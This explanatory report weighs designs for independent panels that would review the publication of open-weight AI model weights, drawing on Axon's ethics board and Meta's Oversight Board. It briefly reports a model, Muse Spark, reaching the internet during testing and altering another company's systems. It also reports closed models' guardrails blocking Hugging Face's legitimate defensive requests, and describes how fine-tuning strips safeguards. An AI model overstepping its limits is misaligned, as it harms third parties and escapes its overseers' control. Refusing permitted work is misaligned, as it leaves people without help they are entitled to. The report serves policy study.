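# Independent expert panels to review the release of open-weight AI models

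## What a release panel would decide, and who decides now

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download, run and alter. A release panel is a group of outside experts that reviews a developer's decision to publish a model's weights. At the end of 2026, developers make that decision themselves. OpenAI invited outside comment before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, but it made the final decision itself.

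Proposals for panels start from the facts that nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights and that the company that wants to publish them also judges whether it should. Most of the evidence on how well such panels work comes from other fields. Meta has an Oversight Board for its content decisions, US research institutions have biosafety committees, and drug regulators consult advisory committees. Technology companies have set up ethics boards, and companies pay commercial firms to review their medical research and rate their bonds.

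### What publishing the weights changes

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which is very expensive. A large model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without repeating the training. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to "open-source" because many of these releases leave out the training data or the full code. Without these, outsiders can't rebuild the model from scratch, but they can change it. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, described the usual methods in 2024. Users can fine-tune a model (train it further on new data), prune it, merge it with another model, or quantise it (store the numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines). These methods typically take much less skill and computing power than training a new model.

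With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests to them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that the developer can still update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor use and shut the system down. The developer loses all of these options once the weights are published. The US government relied on this kind of control in the summer of 2026. It directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their cyber capabilities, and later asked OpenAI to limit an early preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" to allow time for capability assessments, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77*.

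The other big difference is that anyone who holds the weights can train away the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. Customers can try the same attack on a hosted model if the developer offers fine-tuning, but the provider can detect it and cut them off. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, that people had deliberately tuned to lack safeguards. He reports that carefully selecting training data makes models roughly ten times more resistant to tampering. Even so, current techniques withstand a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning at best. Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident, as Özcan and colleagues note, and standard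 tests often miss it.

The developer also loses track of who uses the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how hard it has become to trace where open models spread and how people use them. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

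A hostile user will not use a model exactly as the developer ships it, so a panel needs to know what the model could do after someone has modified it. One way to find out is malicious fine-tuning, in which testers train the model before release to be as dangerous as they can make it. OpenAI did this to gpt-oss and concluded that the model did not pose "substantially" greater danger, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since.

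A panel would also have to count the benefits of publication, which are just as hard to take back. Researchers can inspect the model, and small companies can adapt it without asking permission. When attackers broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company turned to closed frontier models for help, but their guardrails blocked the requests. It instead defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Episodes like this are part of the reason some people oppose release panels altogether.

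### The verdicts open to a panel

A panel could let the release go ahead as planned. The usual test is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what existing models and public information already make possible. That baseline changes quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, put leading open models less than a year behind leading closed ones. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put two of the newest open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo, 93 and 177 days behind. He counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it. If the lag is that short, a panel's estimate of marginal risk could be out of date within months, and a panel that meets twice a year would be too slow.

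The panel could also approve release once the developer has met certain conditions, such as filtering hazardous material out of the training data or repeating a test that it ran badly. The developer has to meet them before publication, because the panel can't withhold a model that is already public. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a version of this conditional approval. American labs would get antitrust protection when they cooperate on security, and in exchange they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. The evaluator would probably find it harder to reject a model under this plan, because everyone would already expect its release.

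Staged access means opening the model in steps, for instance as a hosted service first and as a download later. Özcan and colleagues propose such tiers, with each step towards openness depending on demonstrated safety. A case from Meta shows why a hosted stage can be useful. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 became available to the public on 9 July 2026. On 5 August Meta disclosed that during cybersecurity testing the model had reached the internet through a testing vendor's misconfiguration and altered another company's internal systems (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Meta could still act on what it had learned because the model was on its own servers. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2.

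Developers already stage releases for their own reasons. RedMonk found that the gap between announcing a model and publishing its weights has been growing, and that the reasons for it have shifted from safety review towards commercial judgment. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but waited 96 days after announcing Llama 3.1 to publish its weights. Developers might therefore object less to staged access than to a panel's other restrictive verdicts.

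Delaying release, with no access in the meantime, is a stronger measure. OpenAI chose to do this in July 2025, when it held gpt-oss back for more safety testing. The value of a delay depends on what others do with the time. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Delaying a still stronger model by a few months could give software makers time to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and getting it to users. But the delay would help little if a competitor published an equivalent model in the second week, and nothing stops a competitor from doing so. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

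Finally, a panel could tell the developer to withhold the weights. Zhang writes that government bodies in the US and the UK have acknowledged this as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that no clear mechanism exists for escalating to it. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. A panel that required proof of safety would therefore never approve a capable model, while one that required proof of danger before withholding a model would approve many based on incomplete tests. Whoever writes the panel's terms has to choose where the burden of proof lies, and that choice may settle more cases than the members' expertise does. In close cases, there is a reason to favour caution, because a panel can later reverse a decision to withhold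 a model but not a decision to release it.

### Design choices and points of pressure

Designs for a release panel differ mainly in four things: membership, authority, money and access.

Membership covers who sits on the panel, who appoints them and who can remove them. Some designs allow removal only for cause, meaning for stated misconduct or incapacity and never for a ruling. Authority is how far the panel's decisions bind the developer. The developer may lawfully ignore an advisory ruling, but a contract, charter, licence or law obliges it to follow a binding one. Some arrangements fall between the two. Under "comply or explain", the developer must follow the advice or publish its reasons for not doing so. A suspensive veto lets the panel delay a release for a fixed time, or until the developer meets stated conditions, but not forbid it permanently.

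Funding arrangements determine who pays for the review and whether the payer can stop. In the developer-pays model, the company under review chooses and pays its reviewer. An irrevocable trust, whose donor cannot take back money already paid in, is one attempt to remove that financial dependence. Access rules cover both what the panel may see (the weights, training data, and internal test results) and what it may publish. The panel can put hazardous or proprietary information in a confidential annex that only named recipients read.

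These choices matter because a developer facing an unwelcome verdict has several ways to press the panel. It can:

- cut the panel's funds, or leave next year's funding in doubt until this year's ruling is out;
- replace members, or let the difficult ones' terms run out;
- narrow the question, for example to whether the model refuses dangerous requests with its safeguards intact;
- withhold evidence, or hand it over too late for anyone to work through;
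- silence the findings with a confidentiality agreement;
- go to another reviewer, which becomes forum shopping when the developer picks the one most likely to approve;
- ignore the ruling and publish.

Several of these pressures can look like ordinary business from inside the company. Budgets shrink, terms end, and lawyers mark documents confidential out of habit. A panel may not be able to tell whether anyone is pressuring it, which is a reason to set rules in advance rather than trust the developer's good intentions.

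The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent evaluation firms, but their companies can limit those firms' access and dispense with their evaluations, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November. A panel can also be independent of the companies and still be exposed to whoever else funds it. The same article describes trouble at the US government's own testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April its new director lost the job within days of getting it, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and according to two former officials, its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. As far as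 anyone has reported, no developer caused any of this, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

### Who decides in late 2026

Developers now make these decisions without a shared standard, and their testing is uneven. The best count comes from RAND, a US research nonprofit. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practice developed around closed models and misses risks particular to open ones. They proposed four criteria for evaluations in proportion to those risks and checked 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none. The researchers devised the criteria themselves and published them after the models came out, so a developer that fell short was not breaking a promise. But if evaluations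 suited to open weights were already normal practice, more than one family should have met all four.

The US government began reviewing some models before release in 2026, but reportedly exempted those with open weights. President Trump signed an executive order in June that set up a voluntary programme to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, officials privately described the resulting framework to leading AI companies. It covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. Accounts differ on whose open models are exempt. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, refers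 to models made by US companies, while The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* is about Chinese ones, and MacCarthy takes the exemption to cover both. The framework's text would settle this, but the White House had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Xinhua adds that open models might face review later if their capabilities advance sharply.

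The White House has not explained the exclusion. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons: anyone can strip the safeguards from open weights, which would make a review "pretty toothless", and an exemption might encourage American companies to publish more models to compete with China. The second reason is a policy preference, but the first seems weak. By Tech Brew's own account, the framework evaluates cyber capabilities, and a measurement of what a model can do is, if anything, more relevant when someone removes the refusals.

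MacCarthy answers the point about safeguards differently, saying that people can also remove them from closed models by fine-tuning or distillation (training a second model on the first one's outputs). That is true, but he leaves out that the provider of a closed model can notice and intervene. His better argument is the Muse Spark case, where Meta's decision to publish the weights of version 1.2 would exempt that version from a review meant for models like version 1.1.

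Nothing reported up to early December 2026 has brought open weights into the programme. In September, six companies signed a separate voluntary accord with the administration on policing themselves. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December to set dates. Each company is to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to aim for an independent committee of its board to meet and review compliance by 31 January 2027. The announced milestones deal with internal controls, such as keeping models out of systems they should not enter, and none concerns the publication of weights. No Chinese developer is among the six, although RedMonk reckons that nearly all of the largest and most capable open-weight models of 2026 come from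 China.

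## Boards that advise: the research community's review board and the company ethics board

An advisory panel is the easiest kind to set up. The developer asks outsiders for an opinion but remains free to publish the weights whatever they say. The two main versions are a shared board that serves many developers and the researchers who study their models, and an ethics board attached to one company. Neither can stop a release, so their supporters rely on publicity to give the advice some force.

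### The case for advice

The practical argument for an advisory panel is that a developer might agree to one. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) expect many companies to oppose a board with binding powers because it would undermine their own authority, and they note that the law may limit how much power companies can hand over. An advisory panel needs no statute and can start with one willing developer. If the realistic alternative is that the developer decides alone, as most do now, an outside opinion that changes even a few decisions is an improvement.

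A board that only advises may also see more. Axon, the US company that makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Board members sent Axon's engineers detailed questions and got detailed answers, and the chief executive regularly came to their meetings, according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). A company would probably show less to a board that could block its products, although this is a guess about motives.

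Advisory boards can also use publicity. MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data* quotes Jeremy Gillula, a member of Axon's board, who said that as far as he knew the board could not force anyone at the company to do anything, and that its power was "the ability to speak". Schuett and colleagues list ways this can hurt a company that ignores its advisers: the board can publish its view and provoke an outcry, members can resign, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can organise. They think the threat from employees could be serious if the company is short of talent.

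For several years, Axon's board influenced the company's decisions. In 2019 it asked Axon not to develop face matching, and Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon Ai Ethics Board*. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided the board's staff. The next year, Axon accepted nearly all of the board's recommendations on Fleet 3, its in-car system for police, as the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* reported. Former members also credit the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

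These accounts come from the board and its own staff, and it is hard to know what Axon would have dropped anyway. The board had found face recognition too unreliable for body cameras, so Axon may have lost little at the time by giving it up. Still, Axon changed several products on the board's advice, which it was free to ignore.

### Case-by-case review for researchers

In May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford proposed a shared review board for foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many uses) in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*. Developers were then following very different policies. Meta had embraced broadly open release, OpenAI offered the public only hosted access, and Google had published papers about its largest models but not the models themselves. Liang and colleagues objected to each developer setting its policy alone because a single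 unsafe release could seriously harm society, and because developers that shared what they had learned would not each have to rediscover the same harms. They also argued that working together could counter the competitive pressure to move quickly and spend too little on responsible development.

Their board would work in five steps:

1. A developer posts a call for proposals, which describes the models on offer and the research it considers most important.
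2. A researcher sends in a proposal of two or three pages, with the goals of the research, the kind of access it needs, and a plan for managing ethical and security risks.
3. The board's chairs assign the proposal to at least three reviewers, one of whom is the developer. The reviewers can question the researcher and negotiate over access. The chairs then sum up the reviews and recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer the proposal.
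4. The developer makes the final decision.
5. If the developer approves, it gives the researcher the access.

The developer can depart from the recommendation, but the wider community would be able to see that it had done so. This is weaker than "comply or explain" because the developer does not have to give reasons. Liang and colleagues put more hope in the discussion, which they expect would sometimes turn up new information and change the developer's mind. They also expect norms to develop from a series of concrete decisions, as in case law, since people who disagree about openness in general may still agree about whether to give one researcher access to one model.

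They defend including developers on the board. A board dominated by developers would not earn public trust, they write, but one without any might get little done and lose touch with reality. They leave open who would appoint the members and who would pay for the board.

The board was not meant to rule on publishing weights to everyone. Liang and colleagues use "release" to mean research access, and they exclude deployment to end users from their scope. Their wider framework does include the general public, as the last of three groups to get access, after trusted colleagues and approved applicants. They say that access should widen to the public only after some time has passed and the model has met a safety standard. But the board's workflow deals with the approved applicants. The board can give weights to one laboratory for one project, but it has no step for deciding whether to post them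 online.

Much of the procedure would not apply to an open-weight release, because anyone could download the model. The reviewers would have no research plan to judge and no promises about handling risk to hold anyone to. A release panel could keep the chairs' written recommendation and the disclosure when a developer overrides it, but it would have to change how a review begins. In the Stanford workflow, the process starts only when the developer posts a call, so a developer that expected an unfavorable recommendation could avoid review by not posting one.

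### Designing a board for one company

A company ethics board avoids the problem of scope because its founders can include release decisions in its remit. Schuett and colleagues divide the design of such a board into five questions.

| Question | Options | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What are its responsibilities? | Advise the directors, oversee model releases, support risk assessments, review risk management, interpret the company's principles, receive whistleblowers | Other teams may test less carefully because they count on the board |
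| What is its legal structure? | A separate body under contract, or a committee of employees | Managers can disband an internal committee, and few companies will accept an external body |
| Who are the members? | The directors or a formation committee pick the first members, and the board or the directors pick later ones | The company can steer the board through appointments |
| How does it decide? | Rules on majorities, quorum and meetings, and advisory or binding decisions | A high quorum or majority can prevent any decision |
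| What resources does it have? | Money from the company, directly or through a trust, or from philanthropists, and information from management, staff or auditors | The company can use the money as leverage, and can withhold facts or bury them in long documents |

The board could write policy on model releases. Schuett and colleagues suggest a strategy that makes hosted access the norm for powerful models, so that the company can check who its customers are and cut off their access. The strategy could also call for staged release, in which the company publishes a small version of a model first and larger ones only if no meaningful misuse appears. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, and some critics objected. The board could also adopt a policy on research findings that are too hazardous to publish.

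Alternatively, the board could examine each release, much as an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on human subjects before it starts. It could assess the model's risks itself, do a "sanity check" of the company's assessment, or commission an outside review. It might also have the power to veto or delay the release.

What a board can do depends on how much time it has. Axon's board had two full meetings a year. A board with that schedule could read a developer's safety report and question a few passages, but it could hardly test a model. The report would reveal little about tests the developer never ran, such as malicious fine-tuning. RAND's survey of open-weight models suggests that such gaps in testing are common. For open-weight models, a board that can commission its own tests therefore seems much more useful than one that only reads what it receives.

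The rules for voting and meeting also matter. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board with too high a quorum may be unable to act, and that one which can meet only at the company's request cannot respond to an emergency. If the members of an advisory release panel fail to agree or fail to meet, the outcome favors release, because the developer has no advice to depart from and publishes the model on schedule.

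Schuett and colleagues describe ethics boards as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates existing work, and they think most of a board's value depends on who its members are. Of the boards they looked at, only Meta's Oversight Board could make binding decisions, and those concerned content on Facebook and Instagram.

### Judging the company's answers

A more recent proposal focuses on who controls AI models rather than on the models themselves. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) would have every AI developer publicly answer three questions. Who inside the organisation can stop a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? An adequate answer includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else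 can measure, and a veto that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A developer that has never used or tested a veto can say so instead.

A small independent body would judge the answers. The paper, published in October, sets it out in a term sheet for discussion:

- **Form:** a foundation or association, registered in a country that strongly protects published judgement. Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands are candidates.
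- **Members:** five to seven named people, drawn from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. They choose their own chair. No laboratory or fund under judgement gets a seat. Members serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members can remove one.
- **Funding:** a levy on participating laboratories and investors, paid into a common pool. Nobody may contribute more than 20 percent, and two years of money must be in place before the first judgement.
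- **Powers:** to publish the answers, a reasoned judgement on each, and a register of who has not replied. The organisation sees its judgement in advance, and the body prints its response alongside, unchanged. The body cannot stop anything.

Rosenbacke and colleagues take one of their precedents from Sweden, where a council of senior judges called Lagrådet gives a public opinion on a proposed law before parliament votes. The judges cannot block the law, but if the government goes ahead against their opinion, the public can see that it did. A release panel could work the same way, publishing its opinion before the developer releases the weights. The analogy is weaker after release, because open weights cannot be recalled the way a parliament can repeal a bad law.

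The funding rule is stronger than anything in the Stanford proposal, but the body would depend on voluntary contributions. Because no contributor may provide more than 20 percent of the funding, the body needs at least five contributors. A laboratory that disliked the body's judgement could withdraw, and if there were only five contributors, the other four could not make up its share without exceeding the cap. The term sheet partly allows for failure by requiring the body to dissolve, and to say so, if no laboratory or fund has taken part after two years.

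The body would also not inspect weights or certify that a model is safe, so a developer could name the executive responsible for a release, describe a well-tested procedure for stopping it, and still publish a dangerous model. But the body could make it hard for the company to claim afterwards that no particular person had decided to release it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues do not think publicity is enough. They define control as the capacity to prevent or interrupt an action while that can still change the outcome, and for irreversible decisions they accept only control exercised beforehand. They propose this body as a second step, after the developers' own published answers. They also want supervisors inside the laboratories, at first under contract and later by law, with authority to halt certain actions, including the release of a model above a stated capability level.

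They see a difficulty with open models, because once the weights are published "there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside". They leave the open-model community to say what independent challenge would look like. But before publication the developer still holds the weights, and a supervisor could sit there as easily as in any other laboratory. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have an interest in companies adopting such reviews.

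### Two boards that closed

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members and promised four meetings that year, starting in April, and a report on the discussions. People immediately complained about one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On 30 March another of the eight, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, said he had declined the invitation, and the next day Google staff started a petition, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019).

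MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* reported that nearly 2,500 employees signed it. They wanted James removed over her views on LGBTQ people, immigration and the environment. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google closed it in an editor's note added to the original blog post.

The problem was how Google had set up the council, since its members had hardly had a chance to advise on anything. MIT Technology Review asked experts what had gone wrong. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute said that companies should publish their criteria for selecting members. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University thought four meetings a year were too few to affect products that change so fast. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted a council with the authority to reject projects. That authority would probably not have saved this council,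 because Google could dissolve it at any time. A slower selection of members by a formation committee, which Schuett and colleagues often recommend, might have saved it.

Employee pressure closed the council, and supporters of advisory boards count on the same kind of pressure. Google's employees had forced the company to retreat from a military cloud-computing contract in 2018, as TIME noted. In 2019 they changed its course again within days, and Google ended up with less outside advice than it had planned. Staff can push a company in any direction they choose, and at a developer known for open models they might well want the weights published.

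Axon's board is a harder case for the supporters because it had been working. In 2021 the company told the board it planned a Taser that could be mounted on drones and robots. Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023) recount in *Axon's Project ION* that the members studied the idea for over a year. They considered only the use they found most persuasive, in which a drone would spare police from having to shoot an armed person, and drew up safeguards for a small trial. In May 2022 they voted 8–4 against even that trial. The majority doubted that police departments would follow the safeguards.

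Less than three weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop the drones for schools. The board had never evaluated that use. Axon told the members of its plans shortly before announcing them, and they objected strongly. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, said he "begged" chief executive Rick Smith to consult it first, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

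Nine members resigned on 6 June. Schuett and colleagues say nine out of eleven, but eleven was the board's size in 2019. Friedman and colleagues, who were among those resigning, count nine out of twelve, which fits the 8–4 vote. The members had accepted from the start that Axon might reject their advice, and it had done so before. In their resignation letter, the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they objected that the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them. That commitment was one of the operating principles Axon had agreed to at the start, and in 2019 the board had called Axon "fastidious" about keeping them. The board and the company had worked together fairly well for four years, but this did not predict what the company would do when its chief executive felt that the moment was urgent.

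### What a resignation costs the company

Supporters of advisory boards can reply that Axon faced consequences for what it did. After the resignations it announced that it was "pausing work on this project". In January 2023 the former members published their reasons and their full list of safeguards, where legislators, police departments and Axon's competitors could read them. A foundation that held Axon shares proposed ending the drone programme and criticised the company for not seeking meaningful input from its advisers. Axon said in its annual report for 2022–23 that it had not shipped a Taser-equipped drone to any client. The board had no legal power, but it had at least helped to slow a product that the chief executive had promoted in public.

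Despite the pause, Axon was again describing robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a long-term opportunity by April 2023, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground vehicles. The Markup found that the old board's reports appeared to be gone from Axon's website. Axon had replaced the board with an advisory council led by one of its executive vice presidents, and the council had put no public reports on the site. Ryan Calo, one of the nine board members who resigned, concluded that "law needs to be a backstop".

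Even Axon's pause would have been worth much less if the product had been model weights. Axon announced its drones before building them, so the board members protested while the company could still change course. A developer can announce a model and publish the weights on the same day, as Meta did with Llama 2. If a panel objects only after the release, the developer may get bad press, but people will already have copied the model.

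Confidentiality terms could make this worse. Axon's board members had signed agreements that let them discuss a product once the company had made it public, but not while it was still in development. In practice, Axon often let members talk to journalists when they asked. But a release panel held to the same written terms could speak only after the weights were public, when it would be too late to prevent any harm. The panel would need the right to say before publication that it had advised against a release, even if it kept the technical reasons in a confidential annex. The developer would also have to wait an agreed period between receiving the advice and posting the weights, so that there was time for others to hear the warning.

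Another weakness of resignation is that members can do it only once. After the nine left, Axon could design the successor board to suit itself. Members of a panel that reviews a new model every few months can't resign over each bad decision, so they would have to save that protest for the worst one. They might let several doubtful releases pass while they waited, and the developer would know they could protest this way only once.

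## A chartered board with its own trust: the Meta Oversight Board as a model

Meta's Oversight Board is harder to get rid of than Axon's ethics board, which Axon could ignore, or Google's council, which Google could close by editing a blog post. The Oversight Board makes final rulings on whether particular posts stay on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and its money comes from a trust that Meta pays into but cannot empty. In 2026, several board members recommended a similar arrangement to AI companies, and Meta discussed whether to keep funding the board.

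### How the board is built

Meta funds the Oversight Board Trust, which it created in October 2019, when it was still called Facebook. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) describes the trust as a non-charitable purpose trust under Delaware law, which serves a stated purpose rather than named beneficiaries. Board members do not work for Meta. The trust owns a limited liability company that signs their contracts and employs the board's staff.

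The Oversight Board's charter (2023) allows between 11 and 40 members, and the Oversight Board (2026) counted 20 in July. Meta chose the first co-chairs itself and then picked the other founding members jointly with them. Now a committee of the board looks for candidates, and Meta, like any member of the public, can only suggest names. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), the full board votes on each candidate, and the trustees formally appoint those who win a majority. Members serve three-year terms and can stay for at most nine years.

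A member can be removed only for cause, which means a breach of the code of conduct. The charter forbids the trustees to remove anyone over a content decision. Two-thirds of the other members must vote for removal, the company's managers must approve it and the trustees must consent. But under the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), the individual trustees automatically serve as the individual managers, so the same people give the last two approvals.

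Meta correctly says in *oversight board facts* that it "can't fire board members", but it appoints the trustees who must agree to any dismissal and names their chair.

### How a case arrives and what binds Meta

The person who wrote a post, or anyone who reported it, can appeal Meta's decision to the board after exhausting Meta's own appeals. Meta can also refer cases. A committee of board members has up to 90 days to decide which cases to take.

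The staff then assign a standard case to five members, at random where possible, with at least one from the region the post mainly affects. The panel can ask Meta for information and consult outside experts before writing its decision. The whole board reviews the draft, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. The board aims to finish within 90 days of announcing that it has taken a case, so an ordinary case can last about six months. Expedited cases have a limit of 30 days. While the board deliberates, the bylaws let Meta make its own interim decision about the post.

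The board cannot review private messages, spam, marketplace listings or anything on WhatsApp unless Meta decides otherwise. Meta also determines whether legal restrictions make a case ineligible, though it must give the board its reasons.

The board's rulings on individual posts are binding. Under the charter, Meta must carry them out promptly unless doing so could break the law. It must also assess whether it can feasibly apply each ruling to identical posts in a similar context. The board's views on policy are only advisory, whether attached to a ruling as recommendations or given in an opinion Meta requested. Meta must consider each recommendation and publicly explain its response, which amounts to "comply or explain".

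Even the board's binding rulings depend on a promise. In the trust deed, Meta and any other donors commit "that they and their respective platforms intend to follow" the board's decisions on individual content. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a critique in a Harvard law journal, argues that the rulings "technically bind no one" and that the board exists "at the whim of its creator". But a promise in a charter still has value because it is public. If Meta left up a post that the board had ordered it to remove, anyone could see the breach, whereas a company that rejects private advice may never have to admit it.

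### The case for copying it at AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos, two board members, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) that AI needs legislation but that oversight cannot wait for it. By the time legislators have dealt with one generation of a technology, companies are selling the next, and they argue that a standing body can respond faster. They accept that moderating posts differs from governing AI, but they think both raise the same problem of how to constrain a private company with great power over the public. They also want AI oversight in place before a catastrophe, whereas Meta created its board in response to several crises.

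They ask AI companies to consider independent bodies that take specific decisions and publish opinions on whether the company is living up to its stated values. They set these minimum conditions for such a body:

- the company cannot take back the money it has paid in;
- members serve fixed terms that end at different times, and nobody can dismiss them except for cause;
- the members come from all over the world;
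- the body publishes its rulings together with its reasons;
- its remit is defined but can adapt as the company's challenges change, and it has a duty to act;
- everyone knows which rulings bind the company and which are only advice, and the company answers both in public.

Yoshino and Lemos also want the body to apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience. The Oversight Board only partly meets this condition. In a Lawfare podcast, Yoshino compared its work to judicial review, with Meta's content rules serving as the statutes. Meta writes those rules and can change them, but the board also applies international human rights law, which Meta cannot change. A release panel would need a similar outside standard, because a developer that expected to fail its own safety test could otherwise lower the pass mark.

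Anthropic already has a governance trust, whose appointees hold a majority of the company's board seats. Yoshino and Lemos call the trust innovative but far too opaque. Its governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve terms of only one year, and shareholders can override the trust under powers that outsiders barely understand.

Their colleague Nossel, in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, found no user rights, appeals or outside review in the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. She argues that an independent body would separate judgment from commercial incentives and force the company to face its trade-offs in public. Most of her examples concern a model's answers, which a board could review after the fact, much as the Oversight Board reviews posts. But she also warns that adding missing constraints will be virtually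 impossible once Claude is "in the wild". Although she was writing about customised and autonomous versions of Claude, the warning applies at least as well to published weights.

Nossel admits that the Oversight Board's powers are "sharply limited", but argues that critics who call it toothless only show how much users need credible recourse. This is a good answer to people who want no oversight at all, but a weaker one to those who think a toothless board lets a company look accountable without changing what it does. All three writers also have a stake, since they sit on the board and it would like to work with AI companies.

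### What the board has done for its money

By the middle of 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions on individual content and more than 300 recommendations. Meta says it had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). The board counts roughly 75 percent of its recommendations as adopted in whole or in part, and Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that this figure is the board's own. Over the same period Meta gave the board more than $280 million, according to Engadget reporting summarised in Quartz (Tolomia 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*).

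That comes to about $1.4 million per decision. This somewhat overstates the cost of each decision, because the money also paid for the policy work and some of it is for future years. Critics have also long complained about the board's pace. Its 200 decisions are a tiny fraction of the millions of requests users have sent in. A slow pace would matter less for a release panel, because a developer publishes only a few important models a year and a panel could review all of them.

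Some of the recommendations changed Meta's practices. After the board criticised Meta's policy on manipulated media, the company adopted new rules for labelling AI content. Turner credits the board's guidance with more specific notices to users whose posts Meta had removed after a government complaint. Over one year, notification rates rose by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram.

The 75 percent figure is harder to interpret. It counts partial adoption as a success and gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a change to the rules on hate speech. A company could accept three-quarters of the advice it receives and still reject everything that would require a major sacrifice. Removing or restoring one post under a binding ruling costs Meta almost nothing, so even perfect compliance with those rulings would reveal little about how a developer would treat an order to withhold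 a model that it had spent a large sum to train.

### From the January 2025 policy change to the talks about AI

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. He reportedly decided this after visiting Donald Trump, then president-elect, and consulted only a "handful" of people at Meta. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* reported that he did not consult the Oversight Board and that a co-chair later said the changes were a "surprise". Under the charter, Meta "may" ask the board for a policy opinion, so it could make the largest change to its content rules in years without asking for one.

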